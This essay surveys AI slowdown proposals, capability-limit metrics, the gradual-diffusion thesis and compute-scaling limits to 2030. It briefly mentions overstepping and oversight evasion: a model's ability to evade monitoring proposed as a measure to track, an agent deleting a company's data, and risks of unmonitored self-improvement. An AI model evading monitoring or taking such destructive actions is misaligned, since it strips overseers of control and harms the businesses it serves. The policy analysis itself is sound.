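Anthropic has started to slow down on its own, to a limited extent. On 30 November Amodei announced that it had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He wanted time to secure the model's parameters against theft and improve its alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it had also paused the general release of new frontier models. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier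 model to improve the capabilities of later ones.

In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project's model estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The postponement is shorter than the delay because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can keep finding better methods while the training run waits, and the run will presumably benefit from them when it starts.

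The waiting periods do more in the group's model, if companies keep to them:

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the takeoff | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait, from January 2027 | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of wide distributions, and the estimate of the longer wait rests on the generous assumption that the rule applies to every small improvement in a model. Still, the pattern makes sense, because under such a rule researchers always work with AI assistants that are somewhat out of date. This slows research only a little while people do most of it, but more once AI does, because each delayed model further delays the next.

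On these estimates, even a 60-to-90-day wait would gain much less than the extra year or two that Amodei wants. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, postponing the automation of white-collar work by a year would take a wait of about seven months. His proposal allows for this, since the agency could lengthen the initial period, and he would also let the government block models outright.

None of these numbers measures safety. If a hundred more people work on alignment for six weeks, they might reduce the risk by more than a delay of two or three days suggests, or they might find nothing useful. The AI Futures Project values the 14-day wait partly as practice, because companies will need to know how to carry out a longer one.

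### OpenAI's limits and the trouble with perplexity

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's essay. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman say it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Downes (2026), in a piece of the same title, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits, which is a fair complaint about any limit without a number.

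OpenAI does have a candidate for the number. Stanciuc (2026) reported a week earlier, in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model might have a perplexity of 6. Researchers more often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and lower is better for both. Pachocki proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and that each promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

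Anthropic's chief science officer replied to OpenAI's proposal four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published loss figures for Anthropic's models, which laboratories rarely share, and offered to work on common measures. He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, since it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three problems with using it as a limit.

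Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns later through reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article, gives the article's examples, all older OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but on Anthropic's scale of overall capability GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

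A company could also easily avoid the limit by adjusting its training to make its loss look worse without weakening the model. And a limit on pretraining alone could make misalignment more likely, because it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of it. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

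Kaplan would keep loss but also track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear but harder to measure, and a company that wanted to avoid a limit could argue for months about how much of a speed-up came from its model. Pachocki never proposed relying on loss alone, so the two companies disagree less than the exchange might suggest. They still lack a measure that is both hard to game and closely tied to the danger.

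### If rivals keep going

The most common objection to slowing down is that others won't. Within the United States, Amodei relies partly on what he calls a race to the top. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon become more interested in it. Mowshowitz accepts that this works but points out that it works well only if Anthropic stays near the front, which encourages everyone else to go faster. Legislation would be more reliable because it binds every company. Amodei concedes that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

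China is a harder problem. Amodei argues, in Mowshowitz's summary, that America has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. How much precaution it can take depends on the size of its lead. Anthropic's hopeful scenario for 2028 has American models 12 to 24 months ahead, and slowing down for an extra year or two would use up most or all of that. The AI Futures Project avoids this problem by seeking a deal, but then has to answer Aschenbrenner's worry that either side could cheat. The July statement is relevant to both approaches, because tools for checking how fast a rival is moving would make either a deal or a unilateral slowdown less risky.

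### Who should hold the brake

Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but objects to letting companies oversee themselves. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Without that backing, he argues, evaluators would share an office with Anthropic's staff, do similar work for perhaps a fifth of the pay, and eventually apply for jobs there. He thinks the arrangement would resemble Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud Andersen failed to stop as its auditor.

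The dismissed OpenAI researchers say their firing has made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or to work openly with outside experts, as they used to. They have an obvious stake in that account, but it lends some support to Karpf's point that a company can withdraw access it has granted voluntarily.

Amodei replies that he wants the law to require all this. He had already called on governments in September to make other companies match Anthropic's commitment to evaluators. His November proposals include mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and he argues that complying with the new rules shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. This answers much of Karpf's argument about enforcement, but not his complaints that Amodei supports only rules that would favour Anthropic and that the industry shouldn't shape its own regulation at all.

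Karpf also wrote that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after an offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Anthropic announced the training delay eleven days later, and its shares rose by about 7%. So we can't tell from the announcement whether the company would accept a delay that investors disliked.

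### What a delay would cost

Slowing down also postpones any benefits AI would bring. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. OpenAI adds that AI already helps find treatments and defend against cyberattacks, and that competition between developers prevents a concentration of power.

Advocates of slowing down reply that doctors and scientists could keep using existing models, and Amodei expects progress to still feel fast. Their more important argument is that a delay postpones the benefits of AI, whereas losing control could forfeit them for good. Suppose, roughly, that AI would bring steady benefits for 100 years. A one-year delay would lose about 1% of the total, so it would be worth accepting if it reduced the chance of losing everything by more than one percentage point. Someone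 who counts only the next 20 years would want a reduction of more than five points.

This calculation favours a short, well-timed delay over a long one. The first year of delay might reduce the risk a great deal and the tenth hardly at all, unless the AI Futures Project is right that alignment needs many years of work. The calculation also treats all benefits as interchangeable, although later benefits would not help a patient who died during the delay.

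## The case that AI will change the world gradually

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will transform economies and societies "on the timescale of decades". They think the cases for securing a lead and for slowing down are both wrong to assume that the rest of the world will feel the effects soon after a laboratory has a powerful enough model.

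When Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal", they mean that it will spread roughly as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and that people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They present this as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. The word has misled many readers, though they also call electricity and the internet normal in the essay, and Narayanan thinks AI could matter as much as the Industrial Revolution.

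If they are right, the next few years are much less critical. AI would take effect one hospital, law firm or factory at a time, and people at each would have a chance to notice and correct mistakes. Many important decisions would still not have been made by 2035.

### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages. Researchers invent methods, companies turn the methods into products, people start to use the products, and eventually organisations and laws adapt. The last two stages together make up diffusion. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides that shares the essay's title, gives each stage an example, a way to measure it and some speed limits:

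| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Herding, as researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much the product helps its users | The last stretch between a good demo and a reliable product |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
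| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Reorganising firms, changing laws and norms |

A better model directly speeds up only the first stage. AI can pass the bar exam, for example, but Narayanan points out that lawyers don't answer bar exam questions all day. The gap between tests and real work has already caused trouble in medicine. Epic, which makes hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander's long reply for the AI Futures Project, quotes the essay's account of this case. Experiences like this make hospitals and their regulators cautious, and they remain cautious when a new model comes out.

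Sometimes the obstacle is an institution that can't change even when everyone would gain. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the costs of not modernising it are enormous and well known.

Slow adoption can also slow progress in AI methods. Narayanan thinks AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing. A self-driving car improves by driving, but nobody will let it drive on many roads until it is good, which helps explain why the technology took decades. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts this picture with *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues also published in April 2025, in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation. This part of the argument has weakened since Narayanan and Kapoor first made it, because laboratories now let models learn by practising on thousands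 of simulated tasks, without waiting for customers. But this method works best where a computer can check the result, and simulated patients are a poor substitute for real ones.

### What happened with electricity and steam

The main historical evidence comes from factories. DeLong's *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* cites the economic historian Paul David, who found that American manufacturers took nearly half a century to reorganise around the electric dynamo, an invention of the 1870s. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Owners who merely swapped the engine for an electric motor gained little. The big gains came after each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. That required new buildings, new layouts and workers with different habits.

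Steam power was also slow to affect the economy. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that its gains came only after 1830, about sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine. IMF (2025) explains that steam-powered industries were at first too small a part of the economy to noticeably affect overall growth, however fast they grew.

oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects to the choice of comparison. Every earlier technology helped people act on their thoughts, but AI does some of the thinking, so it may belong in a class of its own. And if the failure of past predictions of upheaval were enough to rule out the next one, then no technology could ever change the world more than its predecessors did.

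AI is also easier to obtain than electric power was. A factory owner in 1900 had to buy motors and rebuild the plant, while a firm in 2026 can get the newest model over the internet, on computers it already owns. Narayanan and Kapoor grant this but say it removes only one of the delays, and probably not the longest. The dynamo spread slowly mainly because people had to work out how to organise a factory around it, and firms still have to do the equivalent for AI. The dynamo's history therefore seems a reasonable guide to the kind of obstacle AI will meet, but a poor one to how many years adoption will take.

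### Why power is more than intelligence

Narayanan argues that cleverness alone would not get an AI around all these obstacles, as someone who expects superintelligence might suppose. "Power is not just a property of the AI system itself," he said on the podcast Hard Fork, as quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025). It also depends on the environment the system operates in, which people control. A model might design a cancer drug in an afternoon, but the clinical trials often need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years.

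He and Kapoor also doubt that AI has much room to outperform people at most tasks. Chess is an exception, because the game depends on calculation and computers calculate faster. They think most tasks are more like weather forecasting, where the atmosphere is too chaotic for any intelligence to make precise predictions a year ahead. They argue that people's learning and tools limit what they can do in most work. Because AI is one of those tools, better AI also improves the people who use it, so the relevant comparison is between an AI working alone and a person working with AI.

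For years a strong chess player with a computer could beat a computer alone, but oliviahelens notes that since about 2013 the human has added nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that most tasks aren't like chess, and they have made two predictions that will help to show whether this is true. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction already looks less secure. According to oliviahelens, the Forecasting Research Institute finds that language models have passed the median member of the public, and its trend line projects that they will match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. To refute the prediction, the models would have to clearly beat those forecasters, not just match them.

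The claim about control is harder to test, because it is partly a recommendation. People could refuse to let AI systems own companies or hire and fire staff. Narayanan thinks they should refuse even if the systems are well aligned, because giving AI systems these powers would in itself be a disaster for democracy and human dignity. But people may not refuse, because a firm that keeps a person in charge of every decision may lose business to one that doesn't.

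### A thesis that new models can't refute

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) published *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* in September 2025, after five months of arguments about their essay, to clarify what they had meant. The guide reduces the essay's thesis to a causal claim that benefits and risks appear when people deploy AI, and that a long chain of events separates deployment from the development of a model. People can intervene at each link in that chain, so they "don't have to fret as much about the speed of capability development".

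The guide came out shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many users and brought the essay new readers. Narayanan and Kapoor told these readers that they had missed the point. The thesis never predicted that models would stop improving, so neither a dull release nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against it. Their position is consistent, but it means that the rapid progress of 2026 can't settle the argument by itself, and that the evidence has to come from what people do with the models.

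Those who expect gradual change argue that much of the evidence for fast adoption measures the wrong thing. A company can deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but its diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. A popular chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, but a year later it had apparently reached only 200 million. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day. The American Medical Association reported that most doctors used AI, but the share who asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% to 12% in a year.

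Some of these figures quickly went out of date. GPT-5 chose automatically when to think, which dramatically increased the use of thinking models, according to the guide. A product change removed what had looked like a limit set by people's habits. The doctors' caution is better evidence for gradual change, because it comes from liability, professional codes and medical device regulation, which no product update can change.

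### Capability without reliability

The most useful new evidence for gradual change comes from Narayanan's July 2026 keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. People in many occupations could use AI for far more than they do, and their most common complaint is that it's unreliable, so his team measured reliability separately from capability. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) describes four parts of reliability. Consistency is whether an agent that can do a task does it every time. Robustness is whether it still works when its surroundings change a little. Calibration is whether it can tell that it has failed, and operational safety is whether somebody can undo the damage when it fails.

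Consistency is the best example of why an ordinary score can mislead. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at the same 70% of its tasks and always fail at the rest, in which case a firm can give it the tasks it is good at. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task, in which case somebody has to check everything. None of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between the two.

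The team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply over that period, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan concludes that for now an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working without supervision, and handling high-stakes work. For example, a general-purpose agent that updates patients' records needs a supervisor because the work is high-stakes.

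The finding is consistent with the fastest trends in AI capability. The best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how many hours the task takes a skilled person. Williams notes that it has been doubling every three to four months since 2024 for certain software tasks. A 50% success rate is good enough for a programmer who can run the code and try again, but it would be far too low for a pharmacy. But the keynote used two benchmarks and models available by mid-2026, so the gap may have narrowed since, and Narayanan himself hopes reliability will keep improving.

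Narayanan also uses software engineering to explain why faster tools needn't mean fewer workers. Engineers decide what to build, write the code, and then test, integrate and maintain it. Writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of the work before AI. If AI did that third instantly and the rest took as long as before, each engineer could do 1.5 times as much work. A tenfold gain would require AI to take over most of the deciding and maintaining as well, and Narayanan thinks those parts are, if anything, growing.

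Earlier predictions of sudden unemployment have proved wrong. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would do the job better within five years. Radiologists adopted AI enthusiastically, and their number has grown. Machine translation came close to human quality nearly a decade ago, yet the number of translators has stayed about the same. But a program that reads scans can't do the rest of a radiologist's job, while the companies behind today's general-purpose models are trying to build systems that could.

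Another claim in Narayanan's keynote already looks doubtful. He said that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great scientific discoveries, though he allowed for exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics. Four months later, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Narayanan could fairly reply that he expects AI to do best where checking is easy, and that a computer can check a proof. But finding a proof is a different task, and mathematicians had failed to find this one for more than 160 years.

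### The exception for self-improvement

Between 2025 and 2026 the thesis changed on AI self-improvement, the point its opponents care about most. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor held that their reasoning applied "even in the face of hypothetical developments such as self-improvement in AI capabilities", and conceded only in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if AI achieved it. In the keynote, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as his example.

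Narayanan says he isn't worried about AI self-improvement, partly because the term covers such different things. It could mean a model that tries thousands of small changes to its own design and keeps the ones that work, which would extend what automated tools have done for years, or a model that replaces the creativity of the whole worldwide research community. He treats self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence as four separate developments, none of which guarantees another. He says a company might achieve self-improvement in the next year without putting anybody out of work, because the obstacles to using AI lie outside the laboratory. By the same reasoning, AI will transform the economy over a couple of decades even if the models stop improving, since people will gradually remove those obstacles.

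He therefore rejects the idea behind the race with China. In his view, AI's economic potential already exists, and the first country to reach some laboratory milestone won't suddenly unlock it. That is a good reply to someone who wants to win the race for economic growth. But Aschenbrenner's argument was about weapons and hacking, which don't depend on how many companies have reorganised to use AI.

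The two camps are closer on self-improvement than their titles suggest. In November 2025 they published a joint article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. In it, the *AI 2027* group says that progress will be continuous but will accelerate rapidly around the time AI automates AI research. Kapoor and the other contributors still agree on several measures, including preventing unmonitored recursive self-improvement. There would be little reason to monitor work inside a company's own laboratory if capability mattered only at deployment.

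### Responsible scepticism

Williams, a writer on philosophy and AI, defends a version of the gradual view that concedes more, which he calls "responsible AI scepticism". Responsible sceptics think that self-improvement will be slower than enthusiasts expect, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and the transformation of society more gradual. They accept that AI is improving fast, and they don't predict that progress is about to stall or assume that human abilities rest on something a machine could never reproduce.

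One of his arguments is that extraordinary events are rare, so anyone who predicts the fastest transformation in human history within the next few years needs unusually strong evidence. This is a sound starting point, but it gets weaker as evidence arrives, and Williams reports that a similar instinct has badly misled forecasters. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with proven records put the chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at only 2.3%. An AI system reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

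Both sides also cite a story Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 forecasting how AI would develop up to 2026. Williams says it has held up surprisingly well. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that its predictions about the technology were "eerily accurate", but add that those about social effects were mostly in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo has admitted. One forecast can't prove much, but this mixed record is what one would expect if AI capability followed a fairly steady trend and society's response didn't.

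Williams finds none of the sceptical arguments conclusive. His case for gradual change is easier to defend than Narayanan and Kapoor's, because it doesn't assume that superintelligence is an incoherent idea or that people will stay in control of AI. It is also less reassuring, because people could still lose control if the change took fifteen years instead of the three that enthusiasts expect, though they would have more warning.

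### Jobs, revenue and a billion users

If AI were transforming economies within a few years, young people applying for their first jobs should feel it early, because it is easier for a firm to stop hiring than to dismiss staff. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young …* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that in the United States, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026).

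The Canadian study also found that youth hiring had fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something other than AI must explain part of the decline there and may explain part of it elsewhere. One possibility is interest rates, which rose steeply at about the time ChatGPT appeared. Together, the studies suggest a real but limited effect on people starting their careers, and no collapse in employment. This is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis. As Derek Thompson says in his account of it, it is normal for a technology to destroy some jobs and create others. A sharp fall in employment among experienced workers in many occupations at once would be much harder for them to explain.

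Evidence on how firms use AI also suggests that it will change the world gradually, though much of this evidence is old. Narayanan's slides cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI but that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, enough to raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. That works out to a productivity gain of about 25% for each assisted hour. At that rate, AI would have to assist a fifth of all working hours to raise total productivity by 5%. More recently, Narayanan says, many companies that rushed to automate processes with agents have been discovering the limits, the costs and sometimes the legal liability, as when an agent deletes a company's data.

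Researchers have started to put AI in charge of small businesses to see what goes wrong. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes simulated vending machines and a real café and shop, where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. It finds that models still struggle with such work. It calls these experiments odd, but the best attempts so far to measure the gap between AI's performance on tidy tasks and on messy ones. Nobody has a good measure of how fast that gap is closing.

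The evidence for fast change is strongest on adoption. More than a billion people now use AI, but that figure alone would not persuade Narayanan and Kapoor, since it includes people who only ask a chatbot for a recipe. Revenue is stronger evidence, because customers don't usually pay twelve times as much for something they have merely tried. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter …* (2026).

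But a year of revenue at that level would come to $68 billion, or about 0.2% of the size of the American economy. This fits the IMF's point about steam, that an industry can grow explosively for years before it shows up in national statistics. That share may not stay small for long, because Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% between the second and third quarters, and two more years at that pace would multiply it by more than twenty. But it had grown by about 144% the quarter before, so the pace is already falling.

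People and firms have started to pay for AI much faster than the comparison with electricity would suggest, which partly weakens the case for gradual change. But four years after ChatGPT, the final stage, in which organisations rebuild themselves and the gains reach the whole economy, has hardly shown up in the figures. Fast adoption could shorten that stage, since firms that already use a tool have more reason to reorganise around it. The statistics can't yet show whether the change will take five years or twenty-five.

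### Effects that need only one capable user

Nearly all the evidence for gradual change concerns effects that depend on broad adoption, such as productivity growth, which requires millions of people to work differently. Other effects need only one capable user, including cyberattacks, some weapons research, and AI research inside the company that built the model. It would be a mistake to apply the same evidence to these effects without checking again whether each limit on the pace of change still holds.

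Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that finds software flaws by itself, shows that people may need to respond to an AI system before it spreads widely. Williams reports that in 2026, AI systems found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. Mythos Preview was available only to selected partners, so it had barely begun to spread. But Firefox's developers couldn't safely take a decade to adapt, because an attacker might soon have a model that found the same flaws.

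The pressure reached far beyond the few organisations with access. Even a company that had never bought an AI product could spend the autumn patching flaws that AI had found. The Associated Press (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes …*, reports that organisations are racing to patch such flaws, and that the patching can itself cause glitches. The US director of national intelligence blamed patching for an outage at the National Security Agency in November.

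Reliability matters much less to an attacker than to a hospital. If an agent breaks into a given system on 5% of its attempts, 50 attempts have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, provided they are independent and nobody stops them. The attacker loses little from the failed attempts. A hospital that used an agent with a 5% failure rate would make a mistake with one patient in 20. The slow growth in reliability that Narayanan measured therefore holds back useful applications of AI more than it holds back cyberattacks.

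Slow institutions can even make AI-assisted attacks more dangerous. When a software maker fixes a flaw, every organisation that uses the software still has to install the fix. The last to do so are often those that Narayanan and Kapoor would expect to adopt AI slowly, such as hospitals and public agencies with old systems. Their caution delays the benefits of AI, but it also gives attackers more time. These organisations can control how they deploy AI themselves, but when an attacker deploys it, they control only their own defences.

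Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that defenders can use the same models, often before anyone else, as Firefox's developers did. Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview was also the kind of intervention at deployment that they say is possible. They also recommend making society resilient, so that it can absorb shocks it fails to prevent. These replies are sensible, but the restriction worked because one company had the model and chose to be careful. It would not work for a stolen model or an open-weight one, which anyone can run without permission.

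Weapons research faces more delay from the physical world. A new missile or pathogen needs materials, equipment, skilled workers and tests, which a model can't supply through more reasoning. Narayanan's example of clinical trials applies in part. But drug trials take 10 to 15 years largely because a company must show that a drug is safe and effective in people, and nobody building a weapon in secret has to satisfy a regulator. A weapon can also do harm without spreading through an economy. The argument gives good reason to expect delay, though probably of years rather than decades.

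The argument for gradual change is weakest for AI research itself. The company that develops a new model is also its first user, has staff who can work with it, and doesn't need approval from customers, courts or licensing bodies. Progress is still limited by computing power, the time that experiments take, and whatever AI can't yet do as well as human researchers. Narayanan gives reasons to think this last limit is large, but they concern what models can do, and his thesis was supposed not to depend on that. His point about the outside world partly holds. A self-improving AI that found a cure for cancer would still have to wait for clinical trials, but it could search the world's software for flaws without any comparable delay.

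## Whether progress will slow when growth in computing power slows

Progress depends on compute even inside an AI company, where nobody has to wait for a hospital or a court. Companies have increased the compute behind frontier models far faster than the economy grows, so they will eventually run short of money, electricity or chips. If AI has not reached a decisive level by then, it will advance more slowly. This is the main reason for singling out the years to about 2030.

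Benjamin Todd published the best-known version of the argument in March 2025, in the article that 80,000 Hours has since updated. Todd thinks AGI is more likely to arrive in the next five years than in the five after that, whereas many people assume the two periods are about equally likely if nobody knows when it will arrive. He thinks researchers are most likely to find more powerful AI while the compute and labour behind the search are growing fastest, and that they are growing fastest now.

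He expects several limits to arrive at around the same time. Companies are already spending tens of billions of dollars on clusters that could train a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute in 2028, but another hundredfold increase would cost trillions. AI chips already take up about half of TSMC's most advanced production. Once that share doubles, growth will depend on new factories and therefore on ASML's machines. If ASML's limit holds chip production to 20% growth a year and each chip improves by 30% a year, compute will grow by only about 50% a year, compared with three- to fivefold a year recently. AI chips may use 4% of American electricity by 2028, so a further tenfold expansion would need 40%. Researchers are also scarce, and the field can't keep growing for long at the rate of OpenAI, which went from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in early 2025.

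Todd estimates that if compute grows more slowly, two years' worth of progress would take three to five years. If the research workforce also grew more slowly, the same progress might take five to seven years. He expects the slowdown to start between 2028 and 2032, but he doesn't treat the limits on compute as fixed. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times as much for it. TSMC has invested only $150 billion in the past five years and could invest far more if AI were generating trillions of dollars.

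### How far training could grow

The most detailed work on these limits comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. It concluded that by 2030 a company could probably train a model with 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, about the same jump as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. It estimated separately how large a training run each limit would allow:

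| Limit | What causes it | Largest run by 2030, as a multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Power stations and grid connections take years to build | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chips | Packaging and fast memory are scarce | 5,000 to 300,000 |
| Data | The supply of text, images and video is finite | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Delays inside the computation | Some steps have to wait for earlier ones to finish | 150,000 to 5 million |

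The ranges are too wide to show which limit will be reached first, although Epoch AI's best guess was electricity, followed by chips. They do suggest that fourfold growth was physically possible until about 2030 and would be much harder to sustain afterwards. Epoch AI didn't try to predict whether anyone would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

Growth from longer training runs may end sooner. Since 2020 companies have made their training runs about 1.4 times longer each year, and longer runs account for roughly a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI thinks runs of more than nine months are uneconomic, and expects companies to reach that length around 2027. Companies would then need more chips to keep training compute growing as fast.

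Epoch AI became more pessimistic in September 2025. Its *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger projects take longer to go from planning to use. A laboratory can rent a small amount of compute immediately, but buying tens of thousands of chips takes about six months, building a data centre takes one or two years, and building an advanced chip factory takes four or five. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds about a year to the wait. The delays accumulate because investors want to see what one stage earns before they pay for the next. On the old trend, a company would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but with the delays Epoch AI expected this around 2035.

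Builders sometimes beat these schedules. Elon Musk's xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, while a project of that size usually takes one or two years. But nobody has built a chip factory nearly that fast. A separate analysis, *Slowdown After 2028*, estimates that repeating this decade's growth in pretraining compute would take until about 2050, unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success by about 2029.

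### A worked example

A simple model shows how much a slowdown would matter. Nobody knows how much compute a decisive level of AI requires, so suppose that each tenfold increase is equally likely to cross the threshold. The chance of crossing it in a given year is then roughly proportional to the logarithm of that year's growth:

*yearly chance ∝ log(growth factor)*

If growth in computing power falls from fourfold to 1.5-fold a year, the yearly chance falls by a factor of about 3.4, the ratio of the base-10 logarithms of 4 (0.602) and 1.5 (0.176). A tenfold increase takes 20 months at the faster rate and 5.7 years at the slower one, so the same chance is spread over a much longer time.

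Suppose each tenfold increase in computing power has a 20% chance of crossing the threshold. Four years of fourfold growth a year would then give a 42% chance. If the threshold was still uncrossed, four more years at 1.5-fold growth a year would give about 15%. With a 2% chance per tenfold increase, the figures would be about 5% and 1%. The earlier years are roughly three times as likely as the later ones in both cases, but a government that might reorganise its policy around a 42% chance would hardly do so for a 5% chance. The model is therefore useful for comparing years, but not for estimating how likely AGI is in any of them.

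It is also only an assumption that each tenfold increase in compute is equally likely to produce AGI. If today's models are nearly good enough, the next increase is more likely to produce it than later ones, and the probability of AGI is concentrated even more in the years before 2030. If AGI requires an idea that more compute doesn't help anyone find, the date depends on when somebody has the idea, and a slowdown in chip production matters much less.

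### Chips, power and money at the end of 2026

The supply of AI chips is still growing fast, but more slowly than it was. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5-fold a year. Growth was roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 chip arrived just after ChatGPT. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. If training compute could grow no faster than these sales, the yearly chance in the worked example would be about a third lower than at fourfold growth.

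For now, the leading laboratories can increase their computing power faster than the world's total grows by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Starting from a quarter of the total and growing fourfold a year, the three laboratories would be using all of it in about three years if the total grew 2.5-fold a year, or about five if it tripled each year. Google, Meta and others will want some too, so the laboratories would reach the limit sooner. This rough calculation gives about the same date as Todd's argument, which uses a different method.

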